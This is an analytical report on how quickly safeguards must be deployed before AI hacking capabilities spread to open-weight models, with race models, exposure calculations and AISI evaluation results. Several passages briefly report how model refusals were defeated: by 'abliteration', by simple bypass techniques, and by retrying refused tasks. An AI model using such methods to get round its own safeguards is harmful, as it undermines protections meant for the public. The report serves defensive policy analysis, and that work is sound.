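# Racing to Deploy Safeguards Before Dual-Use AI Capabilities Spread

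## Why safeguards face a deadline

A *dual-use capability* is an ability of an AI system that is useful to both defenders and attackers. A model that finds flaws in software can help a browser maker fix them or help a thief break in, and a model that guides laboratory biology can speed up work on a vaccine or a weapon. A *safeguard* is any measure that reduces the harm such a capability can do, whether it applies to the model, to who may use it, or to the world outside it. Dual-use capabilities usually appear first in *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, which a few companies run on computers they control and can restrict as they choose. Months later, a model of similar ability tends to become available as a free download. Any protection that depended on restricted access stops working then, so its replacement has to be working by that time.

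### April to August 2026

A recent example comes from computer hacking. On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release, according to Chmura (2026) in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. The model was notably good at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw in a program to take control of someone's machine. Anthropic claimed in its announcement, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the break-in in six of ten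 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to Mythos to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported the view of Drew Dennison, a founder of the security firm Semgrep, that no freely downloadable model came close to Mythos on exploits. On 14 August, the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It delayed the download by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After tests with vetted security partners, described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model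 under a permissive licence.

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit in 56 of 410 attempts and GLM-5.3 in 50, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so its tests deserve some caution. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which ranked GLM-5.3 first among freely downloadable models on cyber capability. That ranking is consistent with Anthropic's finding but doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview.

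GLM-5.3 is an *open-weight model*, which means that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters (or weights), the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The *lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its appearance in an open-weight one. On Anthropic's figures, the lag was a little under five months for building a working attack, which took open-weight models until August. Other capabilities have different lags. *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, published by The Decoder, reports that in April the security company AISLE showed eight models a function in which Mythos Preview had found a flaw, and all eight recognised it, including a small open-weight model. There was therefore no lag for recognising a flaw in code that a person had already picked out.

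Several kinds of safeguards were in use during those months. *Model-level safeguards* are built into or around the model, and include training it to refuse malicious requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and removing dangerous material from its training data. Z.ai said it had given GLM-5.3 request screening, monitoring and refusal training, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. *Managed access* temporarily limits a capable model to vetted users, usually defenders, as in Project Glasswing. *Societal safeguards* are protections outside the model, such as software patches, the screening of DNA orders or stockpiles of masks.

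### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

A capability can spread without any leak or theft, because the cost of reproducing it falls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the fall to better hardware and better algorithms. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar buys from AI chips doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, the computation needed to reach 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-labelling test, halved every nine months.

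The gains multiply, so together they should halve the cost of that fixed result about every six and a half months. At that rate, a cost of $1,000 in 2017 would fall to roughly $6 by 2021. The actual cost fell from over $1,000 to $5. Language models offer a rougher check. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

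Pilz and colleagues write the relationship as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money a developer invests in computation, *p* is the performance of the resulting model, and *f* is the current efficiency, which rises over time. As efficiency rises, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance shrinks, so more and more actors can reach it (the *access effect*). The performance that a given investment buys also grows, for the leaders as well as everyone else (the *performance effect*).

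Suppose a dangerous ability, "Capability X", appears once performance passes a *threshold*, a level at which risk changes sharply. The largest investor passes it first. Some time later a mid-sized company passes it on an unchanged budget, and eventually an individual does. By then the largest investor is far beyond X and may have discovered the next dangerous ability, Y. A similar pattern appeared in August 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had caught up with the frontier of April, but Mythos 5, a newer restricted model from Anthropic, was ahead of it. On Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had independently verified, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

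If a task has a performance ceiling, as reading handwritten digits has had since the early 2000s, followers catch up with the leaders and stay caught up. Rising investment, by contrast, widens the gap. More importantly, the simple version of the model assumes that each actor can use only systems it has trained itself. But once a developer publishes a system's weights, everyone else can use them without paying for training. The lag then ends when the first developer both able and willing to publish reaches the threshold, which may be years before an individual could afford the training.

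Running the model also gets cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. In an older pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices and real costs may differ, but Opus 4.5 cost more than 40 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

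### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns whichever models are currently the most advanced. A government has a frontier target if it wants to know how fast AI is progressing or to limit how many players can build the largest systems, and it can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of reaching that level drops over time, so the number of people and machines to watch keeps growing. Toner's example is export controls on advanced chips, which may restrict who can assemble hundreds of thousands of chips for a frontier model but are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight in a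 basement.

Misuse by hackers or terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, meaning that an attacker who needs one capability gains nothing from waiting for another. Toner therefore argues for using the time before a capability spreads rather than trying to block access indefinitely. She calls this time the *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can build defences against it.

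Policy can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, which postpones the date a capability becomes widely available, or by improving forecasts, which lets defenders start work earlier. For forecasting, Toner values trials that measure *uplift*, the increase in a person's success at a harmful task from using an AI model. In her view, developers' tests had already given clear enough warning that models would help novices create known pathogens, so the buffer for that capability had begun.

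Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if several threats arrive together or if critical infrastructure operators are very slow to change their practices. She adds that there would be almost no buffer if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### What an open release ends

While a model stays closed, its developer handles every request and can monitor for misuse, block harmful requests with classifiers (programs that detect them), ban users, fix safeguards that someone has defeated and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. AISI says a developer permanently loses all of these options by publishing the weights. People can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines that no one monitors, and the developer cannot recall those copies. Managed access to that model also ends, because vetted users no longer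 have anything that others lack.

Refusal training is built into the weights, but whoever holds them can usually undo it. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers used a technique called "abliteration" to weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving its ability to perform most of its normal tasks. Attackers may not need to alter the model at all. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks from AISI, which got round the refusals by retrying the same task a few times.

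Some model-level safeguards are harder to reverse than others. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of unlearning, which removes a subject such as virology from a trained model. As is usual with dual-use capabilities, this also takes the knowledge away from students and medical researchers.

Open release also helps defenders. Organisations can run an open-weight model without sending private data to its developer, and AISI uses such models in its own safety research. Z.ai argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few closed developers should not decide who gets them. Even if that argument is right, safeguards still face a deadline, because attackers can download the same models.

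### Adaptation outside the model

Societal safeguards keep working after an open release because they don't depend on controlling the model. Bernardi and colleagues suggest finding them by breaking the path to harm into steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. An intervention can come before any of these steps. Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write emails tailored to trick particular employees (spear phishing), then sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state.

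| Step in the chain | Intervention before that step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Capability-modifying | Train the model to refuse more harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Capability-modifying | Release the model in stages, or only through an interface that the developer controls |
| Harmful use | Avoidance | Make the names and contact details of staff harder to obtain |
| Initial harm | Defence | Train staff to recognise phishing; let very few people open sensitive files |
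| Wider impact | Remedy | Keep some false documents on the servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen ones |

Avoidance, defence and remedy make up *adaptation*, which Bernardi and colleagues define as reducing expected harm without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. They compare it to flood defences, which reduce the damage from warming that emissions cuts fail to prevent. To adapt, a society has to repeat a cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it works. *Resilience*, in their usage, is the capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

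Their historical examples suggest that societies can adapt, but slowly. Societies took decades to act on smoking after the evidence against it was widely understood. According to AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, road deaths began to fall only around 1970, although cars had been spreading throughout the century. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and new norms on drink-driving all contributed to the fall. In both cases people learned from harm that had already happened. A lag of a few months leaves little time for that, so at least the first round of the cycle has to rely on forecasts. Bernardi and colleagues give an example of such early action, in which two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure in anticipation of AI systems that find software flaws.

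### Offence, defence and installation

How much preparation is needed for a capability depends on its *offence–defence balance*, or how much it helps attackers relative to defenders. The idea comes from military strategy and international relations. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to AI by asking how easy offensive and defensive uses are to develop and deploy, how effective they are, and how they affect society. They find that the same system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. They expect attackers to have an advantage in many fields, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting against every possible one.

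If the performance effect means that the leaders always have better models, defenders could use those models to stay ahead of whatever attackers can download. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model may find a flaw before a weaker one can exploit it. They doubt it would work in biology, where even a very capable protein predictor may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker one. Toner accepts this approach as one part of using the buffer well, but not as a substitute for the rest.

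Even in cybersecurity, a better model at first gives defenders only knowledge of a flaw. Someone has to confirm the flaw and tell the software's maintainers, who have to write, test and publish a fix. Every user's machine then has to install it. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but a computer still running the old version is as vulnerable as before. Protection therefore depends on *coverage*, the share of the systems or people at risk that a safeguard protects at a given time. *Exposure* is the unprotected share added up over time, starting when the capability has spread. If a quarter of machines lack a fix for the first two months after that date and all have it from then on, exposure is half a month per machine.

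Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the risk of attack, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. The *patch gap* is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could build attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet shipped. Defenders who find a flaw during the buffer therefore still have to get the fix onto users' machines before the buffer ends.

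## Race models and threshold models

How much of that work defenders finish in time depends mainly on how long they have and how fast they go. A *race model* measures both in units of time, so that a month's delay in a capability's spread can be compared with a month saved in deploying a safeguard. The simplest such model uses two numbers. It is an illustration built from standard mathematics, and the values below are round figures, not estimates for any real safeguard.

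### A race with a known deadline

The clock starts at time 0, when a dual-use capability first appears in a closed frontier model. The capability spreads after the lag, *L*, which has recently been about four to seven months. Defenders start deploying a safeguard at time 0, and each month they reach the same fraction of the machines (or people) that still lack it. Coverage at time *t* is then:

1 − e^(−t/T)

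Here e is about 2.718, and *T* is the *deployment time constant*, which is larger when deployment is slower. Coverage is 63 per cent after *T* months and 86 per cent after 2*T* months. If *T* is six months, the unprotected share halves every 4.2 months. Going from 90 to 95 per cent coverage therefore takes as long as going from zero to 50 per cent.

By the time the capability spreads, coverage has been growing for *L* months, which leaves an unprotected share of e^(−L/T). Deployment continues after that date. Adding up the shrinking unprotected share over all later months gives the exposure:

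exposure = T × e^(−L/T)

With *T* at six months and a lag of seven months, 31 per cent of machines are unprotected when the capability spreads, and average exposure is 1.9 months per machine. Most machines have the safeguard in time, but a minority go without it for much longer than the average. With a lag of four months, 51 per cent are unprotected when the capability spreads, and average exposure is 3.1 months.

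If defenders can't regain the lost lag but can cut *T* from six months to four, a four-month lag leaves 37 per cent of machines unprotected when the capability spreads, which is still worse than the 31 per cent under the longer lag. Exposure is only 1.5 months, though, because the remaining machines get the safeguard sooner. Faster deployment helps both before and after the capability spreads, whereas extra lag helps only before. For small changes, cutting a month from *T* reduces exposure by 1 + L/T times as much as adding a month to *L*, which is 1.7 times as much at a four-month lag and a six-month *T*.

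Faster deployment isn't necessarily the better policy, because it may take far more effort. Delaying a download requires persuading only one developer, while speeding up deployment may require changes at thousands of organisations. But a short delay doesn't achieve much. A two-week wait like Z.ai's would reduce exposure by about a week in the four-month case.

Many safeguards also need preparation before anyone can install them. If preparation takes two months, defenders lose the first two months of the lag, and exposure in the seven-month case rises from 1.9 to 2.6 months. When preparation takes longer than the lag, coverage is still zero on the day the capability spreads. If preparation takes nine months and the lag is four, everyone is unprotected for five months, and deployment then adds six months of exposure, for a total of eleven. Such a safeguard would benefit most from an earlier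 start.

### When neither date is certain

Nobody knows in advance when a capability will spread or when a defence will be ready. A simple model treats both times as random, with each event having the same chance of happening in any month if it hasn't happened already. If spread takes six months on average and a complete defence takes twelve, spread is twice as likely as the defence to arrive in any short period, so the defence comes first one time in three. If both dates were fixed at their averages, the defence would never come first.

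Halving the average wait for the defence from twelve months to six raises its chance of coming first to one in two, as does doubling the average wait for spread from six months to twelve. But a faster defence does more to shorten the average period without a defence after spread. This period is eight months in the original case, counting cases where the defence comes first as zero. It falls to three months with the faster defence and to six with slower spread.

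Assuming an equal chance of spread in every month is crude for open-weight models, because their developers get closer to a given capability over time, so very early spread is probably less likely than the assumption implies. Even without that assumption, uncertainty about the lag raises expected exposure. If the lag is equally likely to be four months or ten, expected exposure with a six-month *T* is 2.1 months, compared with 1.9 if the lag is known to be seven. Shortening the lag by three months adds more exposure than lengthening it by three months removes, so defenders who plan for the average lag will be slightly underprepared.

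### Deadlines that somebody sets

Software security researchers have long worked on a similar timing problem. Someone who discovers a flaw has to decide how long to keep it secret while the vendor, the company that makes the software, prepares a fix. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) gives an example. If researchers publish at month 0 without warning the vendor, attackers can exploit the flaw at month 3 and the vendor deploys a patch at month 6, so users face three months of attacks. If the researchers tell the vendor first and publish six months later, users are already safe when the flaw becomes public. In the race model's terms, the first choice has a lag of three months and a safeguard that reaches everyone at once in month 6. The second choice is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw during the wait, and capable open-weight models make that harder to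 count on.

More detailed models represent a flaw's history as a series of dates. According to *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh proposed an early life-cycle model for vulnerabilities, and Frei and colleagues later measured the gap between the availability of exploits and of patches, using about 27,000 vulnerabilities disclosed over a decade. The VTEM framework uses nine dates, from the flaw's introduction to the installation of a fix. It defines an organisation's "time of exposure" as the installation date minus the date of the vendor's solution.

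VTEM's time of exposure differs from exposure in the race model, which starts when the capability has spread. Suppose a vendor releases a fix in month one, attackers become able to exploit the flaw in month seven, and a company installs the fix in month ten. The company's exposure is nine months under VTEM and three in the race model. VTEM's measure is useful for judging how quickly the company acts, while the race model's is useful for estimating the danger it was in. Both are hard to calculate worldwide because, as VTEM's creators observed, vendors and coordinators seldom publish the dates.

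Economists have asked what deadline a public body should set for vendors to patch software flaws. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a policy that gives a vendor a protected period, whose length affects both how fast the vendor works and how good the patch is. The literature review *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes the planner in this model as trying to get faster patches without giving up too much quality. Extensions of the model account for workarounds and for some users not installing the patch. The review also covers a 2007 study that modeled such grace periods and found that their effects are not obvious, particularly when several vendors share a flaw.

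These results bear on the race model's assumption that *T* stays the same whatever the lag. If a vendor works faster under a deadline, a shorter lag might reduce *T*. Cutting the lag from seven months to four does not increase exposure if it also prompts defenders to cut *T* from six months to about four and a half. If a seven-month lag instead encourages people to relax, so that *T* rises to eight months, exposure is 3.3 months, which is worse than with a four-month lag and a six-month *T*. Haste can also lower the quality of a fix, and Arora and colleagues make quality part of the problem. A hurried fix that fails on one machine in ten adds a tenth of a month of exposure every month until someone replaces it.

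In disclosure models, a coordinator can choose the deadline for a single flaw and extend it if the vendor needs more time. No single body has that control in the race to deploy safeguards, because the lag between closed and open-weight models depends on many developers.

### More effort on both sides

AI also increases the amount of searching that attackers and defenders can do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked who gains when both sides invest more. Their central example is the *zero day*, a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. If a system contains *N* flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find *A* of them and the defender's is enough to find *D*, the expected number of zero days is:

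A × (N − D)/N

The expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender missed. Neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*. In a system with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the attacker expects 1.6 zero days when each side can find two flaws. The number peaks at 2.5 when each can find five, falls back to 1.6 at eight, and reaches zero at ten. Equal increases in effort help the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

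*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the result to two features of software. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, and a fixed system contains a finite number of flaws. At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued on similar grounds that searching for flaws does little for defence, since attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. The formula supports his argument when effort is low. If each side can find one of ten flaws, the defender's work reduces the attacker's expected zero days only from 1 to 0.9.

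The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion. A wall along an entire border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, because an invader can go through the gap. They then give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. Full defence at any one point must defeat an attack there, and enough investment must allow full defence at every point. Lower investment must leave gaps worth attacking, and the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point.

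Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and a ship fires ten interceptors at ten incoming missiles, two missiles get through on average. With a hundred on each side, twenty do. Because interceptors sometimes miss, the attacker keeps gaining as both sides invest more. The paper leaves attacks with pathogens to future work, so its conclusion about software doesn't carry over to biology without further argument.

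Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding tools ambiguous. More searching may favour attackers at first, but the tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which favours defenders. The second effect could matter a good deal if attackers use an open-weight model similar to one that defenders used months earlier. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defence to benefit in the long run if tools could find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

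Their model has a single round, in which both sides apply all their effort at once, so it can't represent coverage that changes over time. They suspected that more rounds would not usually change the pattern but had not explored this in depth. The model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which ignores the time owners take to install fixes. Combining it with the race model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose each side has found eight of the ten flaws, defenders issued all their fixes at time 0, and 31 per cent of machines lack any given fix when the capability spreads. On an average machine, attackers can use 1.6 flaws that defenders never found and about 2.0 that defenders fixed but the owner hasn't patched. Even with excellent discovery, slow installation would account for more than half of the usable flaws.

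### Capability thresholds

In the race described so far, the safeguard starts when the dangerous capability appears. In practice, someone must first notice the capability and decide to act. A developer or government can make that decision in advance by setting a *capability threshold*, a level of ability that triggers a safeguard once a model reaches it. Pilz and colleagues point out that the lag helps defenders only once a developer has discovered what its model can do. If discovery takes two months, defenders lose two months of the lag.

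A lower threshold recovers some of that time. If deployment starts three months before the dangerous capability appears, exposure falls from 3.1 months to 1.9 in the four-month case, the same reduction as three more months of lag would bring. But a lower threshold also produces false alarms. If the dangerous capability follows only half the time, the expected reduction in exposure is 0.6 months rather than 1.2, while the drawbacks of acting occur every time. For software patches these drawbacks may be small, since patches repair real flaws in any case. Restricting a model to vetted users is more disruptive, because everyone else goes without it for a danger that may never arrive.

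It is also hard to choose what a threshold should measure. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's *performance*, its score on a direct measure such as next-word prediction, from its *capabilities*, the problems it can solve in the world. Performance rises smoothly with more computation, but capabilities may emerge abruptly and are harder to predict. A threshold based on performance is easy to monitor, but a sudden jump in ability may come before the model reaches it. A threshold based on the ability itself is more clearly connected to harm, but may give no warning before a model passes it.

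### Coverage thresholds and the value of delay

In the race model, every additional protected machine helps by the same amount. When a disease spreads from person to person, high enough vaccination coverage also makes outbreaks shrink. Epidemiologists write *R*₀ for the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody has immunity. If vaccination protects a share *c* of the population, one case infects only *R*₀ × (1 − *c*) others on average. The outbreak shrinks once that number is below one, which happens when coverage exceeds 1 − 1/*R*₀. This level, the *herd immunity threshold*, is 67 per cent for an *R*₀ of 3 and 90 per cent for an *R*₀ of 10. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, behaves similarly.

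In the race model, coverage reaches the herd immunity threshold after a time of *T* ln *R*₀. If *T* is six months, this takes 6.6 months for an *R*₀ of 3 and 13.8 months for an *R*₀ of 10. A seven-month lag is therefore just long enough when *R*₀ is 3 and far too short when it is 10.

The value of a few extra months of lag then depends on when the harm happens. Suppose protection works only above 90 per cent coverage.

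| Lag | Deployment time constant | Unprotected at spread | Exposure | Time below 90% coverage after spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 51% | 3.1 months | 9.8 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 31% | 1.9 months | 6.8 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 37% | 1.5 months | 5.2 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 17% | 0.7 months | 2.2 months |

If an attack is certain to succeed as soon as the capability spreads into a gap, all four cases end in the same disaster. With a six-month *T*, lengthening the lag from four months to seven prevents nothing. Thirteen months would still be too short, but fourteen would prevent the disaster. To be safe with a four-month lag, defenders would have to cut *T* to about 1.7 months.

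If harm accumulates while coverage is too low, the same three months are valuable because they shorten the dangerous period from 9.8 months to 6.8. Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent in each month below the threshold, three more months of lag reduce the total chance from 40 per cent to 30 per cent, while cutting *T* to four months instead reduces it to 23 per cent. If the monthly chance is 50 per cent, the extra lag reduces the total only from 99.9 to 99.1 per cent. People who disagree about whether a short delay is worthwhile may therefore agree about the lag and the speed of deployment, but disagree about how quickly someone would use the capability.

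Herd immunity itself gives little support to the all-or-nothing case. With an *R*₀ of 3 and half the population immune, each case still infects 1.5 others, so the outbreak grows, but much more slowly than if nobody were immune. Partial coverage leaves more time for other measures. The formula also holds only if people mix at random and the vaccine always works. If a vaccine protects only 80 per cent of those who receive it, 83 per cent of people must take it when *R*₀ is 3, and vaccinating everyone would not be enough when *R*₀ is 10.

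### Weakest links

A company network may require 100 per cent coverage, because an intruder who gets into one unpatched machine may be able to reach the rest. If ten machines receive a fix independently, at the seven-month lag and six-month *T*, average coverage at the moment of spread is 69 per cent, but the chance that all ten have the fix is about 2 per cent. Even at 90 per cent coverage, the chance is only 35 per cent.

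The last machine in a network of ten gets its fix after 17.6 months on average, and the last in a network of a hundred after 31 months. Cutting *T* to four months shortens the average wait for ten machines by almost six months, to 11.7 months, whereas three more months of lag shorten the dangerous period by three months at most. A company that can update all its machines at once avoids the problem, so central control of updates may be worth more than a faster response from individual staff.

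Incentives also matter when the machines belong to different owners. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) studied how much of a shared good people provide when their contributions combine in different ways. Economists usually assume that contributions add up. Under a *weakest-link* rule, the smallest contribution determines the result, and under a *best-shot* rule, the largest does. Defence against AI-assisted hacking has elements of both. Finding a flaw in shared software takes only one capable team, which makes it a best-shot problem, but protecting a connected network depends on its least careful member.

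Hirshleifer showed that people come closer to providing enough under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and fall further short under the best-shot rule. When one failure ruins everyone's effort, nobody can rely on others to do the work. He used this to explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, using experiments where people contributed in sequence. Free riding (benefiting from others' contributions without contributing) followed the predicted order.

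The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer security and reached a less comfortable conclusion for defenders who differ from one another. Each defender pays for its own effort and benefits if the shared system works, so it adds effort until the extra reliability is no longer worth the cost. Suppose two firms value a working system equally, but effort costs the second four times as much. If we choose convenient numbers and a convenient curve linking effort to reliability, the first firm would stop at 90 per cent reliability if it acted alone, and the second at 60 per cent. The social optimum is the level of effort that gives the greatest total benefit after costs.

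| How efforts combine | Reliability when each firm chooses for itself | Reliability at the social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Efforts add up | 90% | 95% |
| Best shot | 90% | 95% |
| Weakest link | 60% | 75% |

The percentages are illustrative, but they follow from Varian's equations. When efforts add up, the first firm does all the work and the second free rides. Under the weakest-link rule, the first firm stops at 60 per cent, because anything more would be wasted. If a third firm with still higher costs joins and would stop at 40 per cent, the whole system's reliability falls to 40 per cent. Voluntary effort reaches the social optimum under this rule only when all the firms have the same costs and benefits, which fits Hirshleifer's more hopeful result. The organisations that have to install patches differ widely in staff and money, so Varian's unequal case seems closer to their situation.

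The remedy also depends on how efforts combine. When they add up, Varian finds that it works to hold the firm with the lowest cost of effort liable for any failure. Under the weakest-link rule, every firm has to make an effort, but a firm that is compensated whenever the system fails has less reason to do so. He therefore recommends a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of care and only a firm that falls below it has to pay. For patching, the standard might be a maximum time for installing critical fixes. This would put pressure on the slowest firms, whose delay determines the result.

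Some networks, however, are stronger than their weakest machine. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists needing only one success as an advantage for attackers, but it also lists attackers' need to penetrate all defences as an advantage for defenders. If an intruder has to pass three independent layers and each is open 31 per cent of the time, all three are open only 3 per cent of the time. An additional layer that stops nine attempts in ten cancels out a tenfold increase in the number of attempts. This works only if the layers fail for different reasons, so three products that share one vulnerable piece of code count as a single layer.

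### Attackers who adapt

In the race model, attacks hit machines at random, but real attackers can look for machines that still lack a fix. Suppose they can attack 100 machines a month out of 1,000. If they choose at random when 31 per cent are unprotected, about 31 attacks succeed that month. If they can identify unprotected machines, all 100 succeed every month until fewer than 100 such machines remain. That happens at 90 per cent coverage, which is reached in month 13.8 if *T* is six months. Attackers who pick their targets can therefore create a coverage threshold even when the technology itself has none.

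Attackers can also find ways round a safeguard, so Corsi and colleagues describe defence as needing continual adaptation. If protection lasts 24 months on average before an attacker defeats it, and redeployment has a six-month time constant, coverage levels off at 80 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent then adds to exposure every month indefinitely. Machines that nobody will update have a similar effect. If they make up 5 per cent of the total, exposure over the first two years after a seven-month lag is 2.9 months instead of 1.8. In both cases, a longer lag postpones part of the harm without preventing it, and defenders need more durable safeguards or have to take old machines out of service.

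Varian closes with a sketch of one attacker and one defender, in which the result depends on whose effort is cheaper relative to what is at stake. If the defender's effort is cheaper, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker's is cheaper, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. On this account, AI could make attacks steadily cheaper with little visible effect until the attacker's effort becomes the cheaper of the two. The sketch can't support a confident forecast, though. Varian assumes that each extra unit of net defensive effort adds less reliability than the last. An attacker who reduces that net effort therefore gains more from each further reduction, and may prefer an all-out attack in cases where the sketch predicts none.

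A public fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Attackers then need only a model that can turn the fix into an attack, not one that can find the flaw. If such a model is already available, the lag is effectively zero on the day the fix is published, and exposure equals *T*, or six months in the running example. Further delaying the release of better flaw-finding models does not help users of that software.

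### More than one date of spread

A single date describes an open-weight release reasonably well, but the access effect of falling training costs spreads a capability gradually. Pilz and colleagues also discuss industrial espionage, which may give one government or criminal group the capability long before the public has it. If half of all attackers gain a capability in month four and the other half in month ten, average exposure is 2.1 months, slightly more than if all of them gained it in month seven. This average understates the problem if the early half includes the most dangerous attackers, for whom the lag is four months.

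Different abilities also arrive at different times, as recognising a flaw and building a working attack did in 2026. An attacker who needs several abilities has to wait for the last of them, unless a skilled person can supply it. The right value of *L* depends on the attack and the attacker, so a single figure for "hacking" may be too long for an expert and too short for a beginner.

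## How far open-weight models trail, and one attempt to hold a capability back

The most direct estimate of the lag in hacking comes from AISI's first public analysis of the question, published in July 2026. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had estimated the lag at six to ten months. If the lag shrinks from eight months to 5.5, the midpoints of those ranges, exposure in the race model rises from 1.6 months to 2.4, assuming a six-month deployment time constant.

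### AISI's two tests

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, each aimed at a particular skill such as finding a flaw, attacking a website, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
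| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI then looked for closed models with similar average success rates and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, at all four levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. There were only eight expert tasks, so the comparison rests on the least evidence at the level that matters most for serious attacks.

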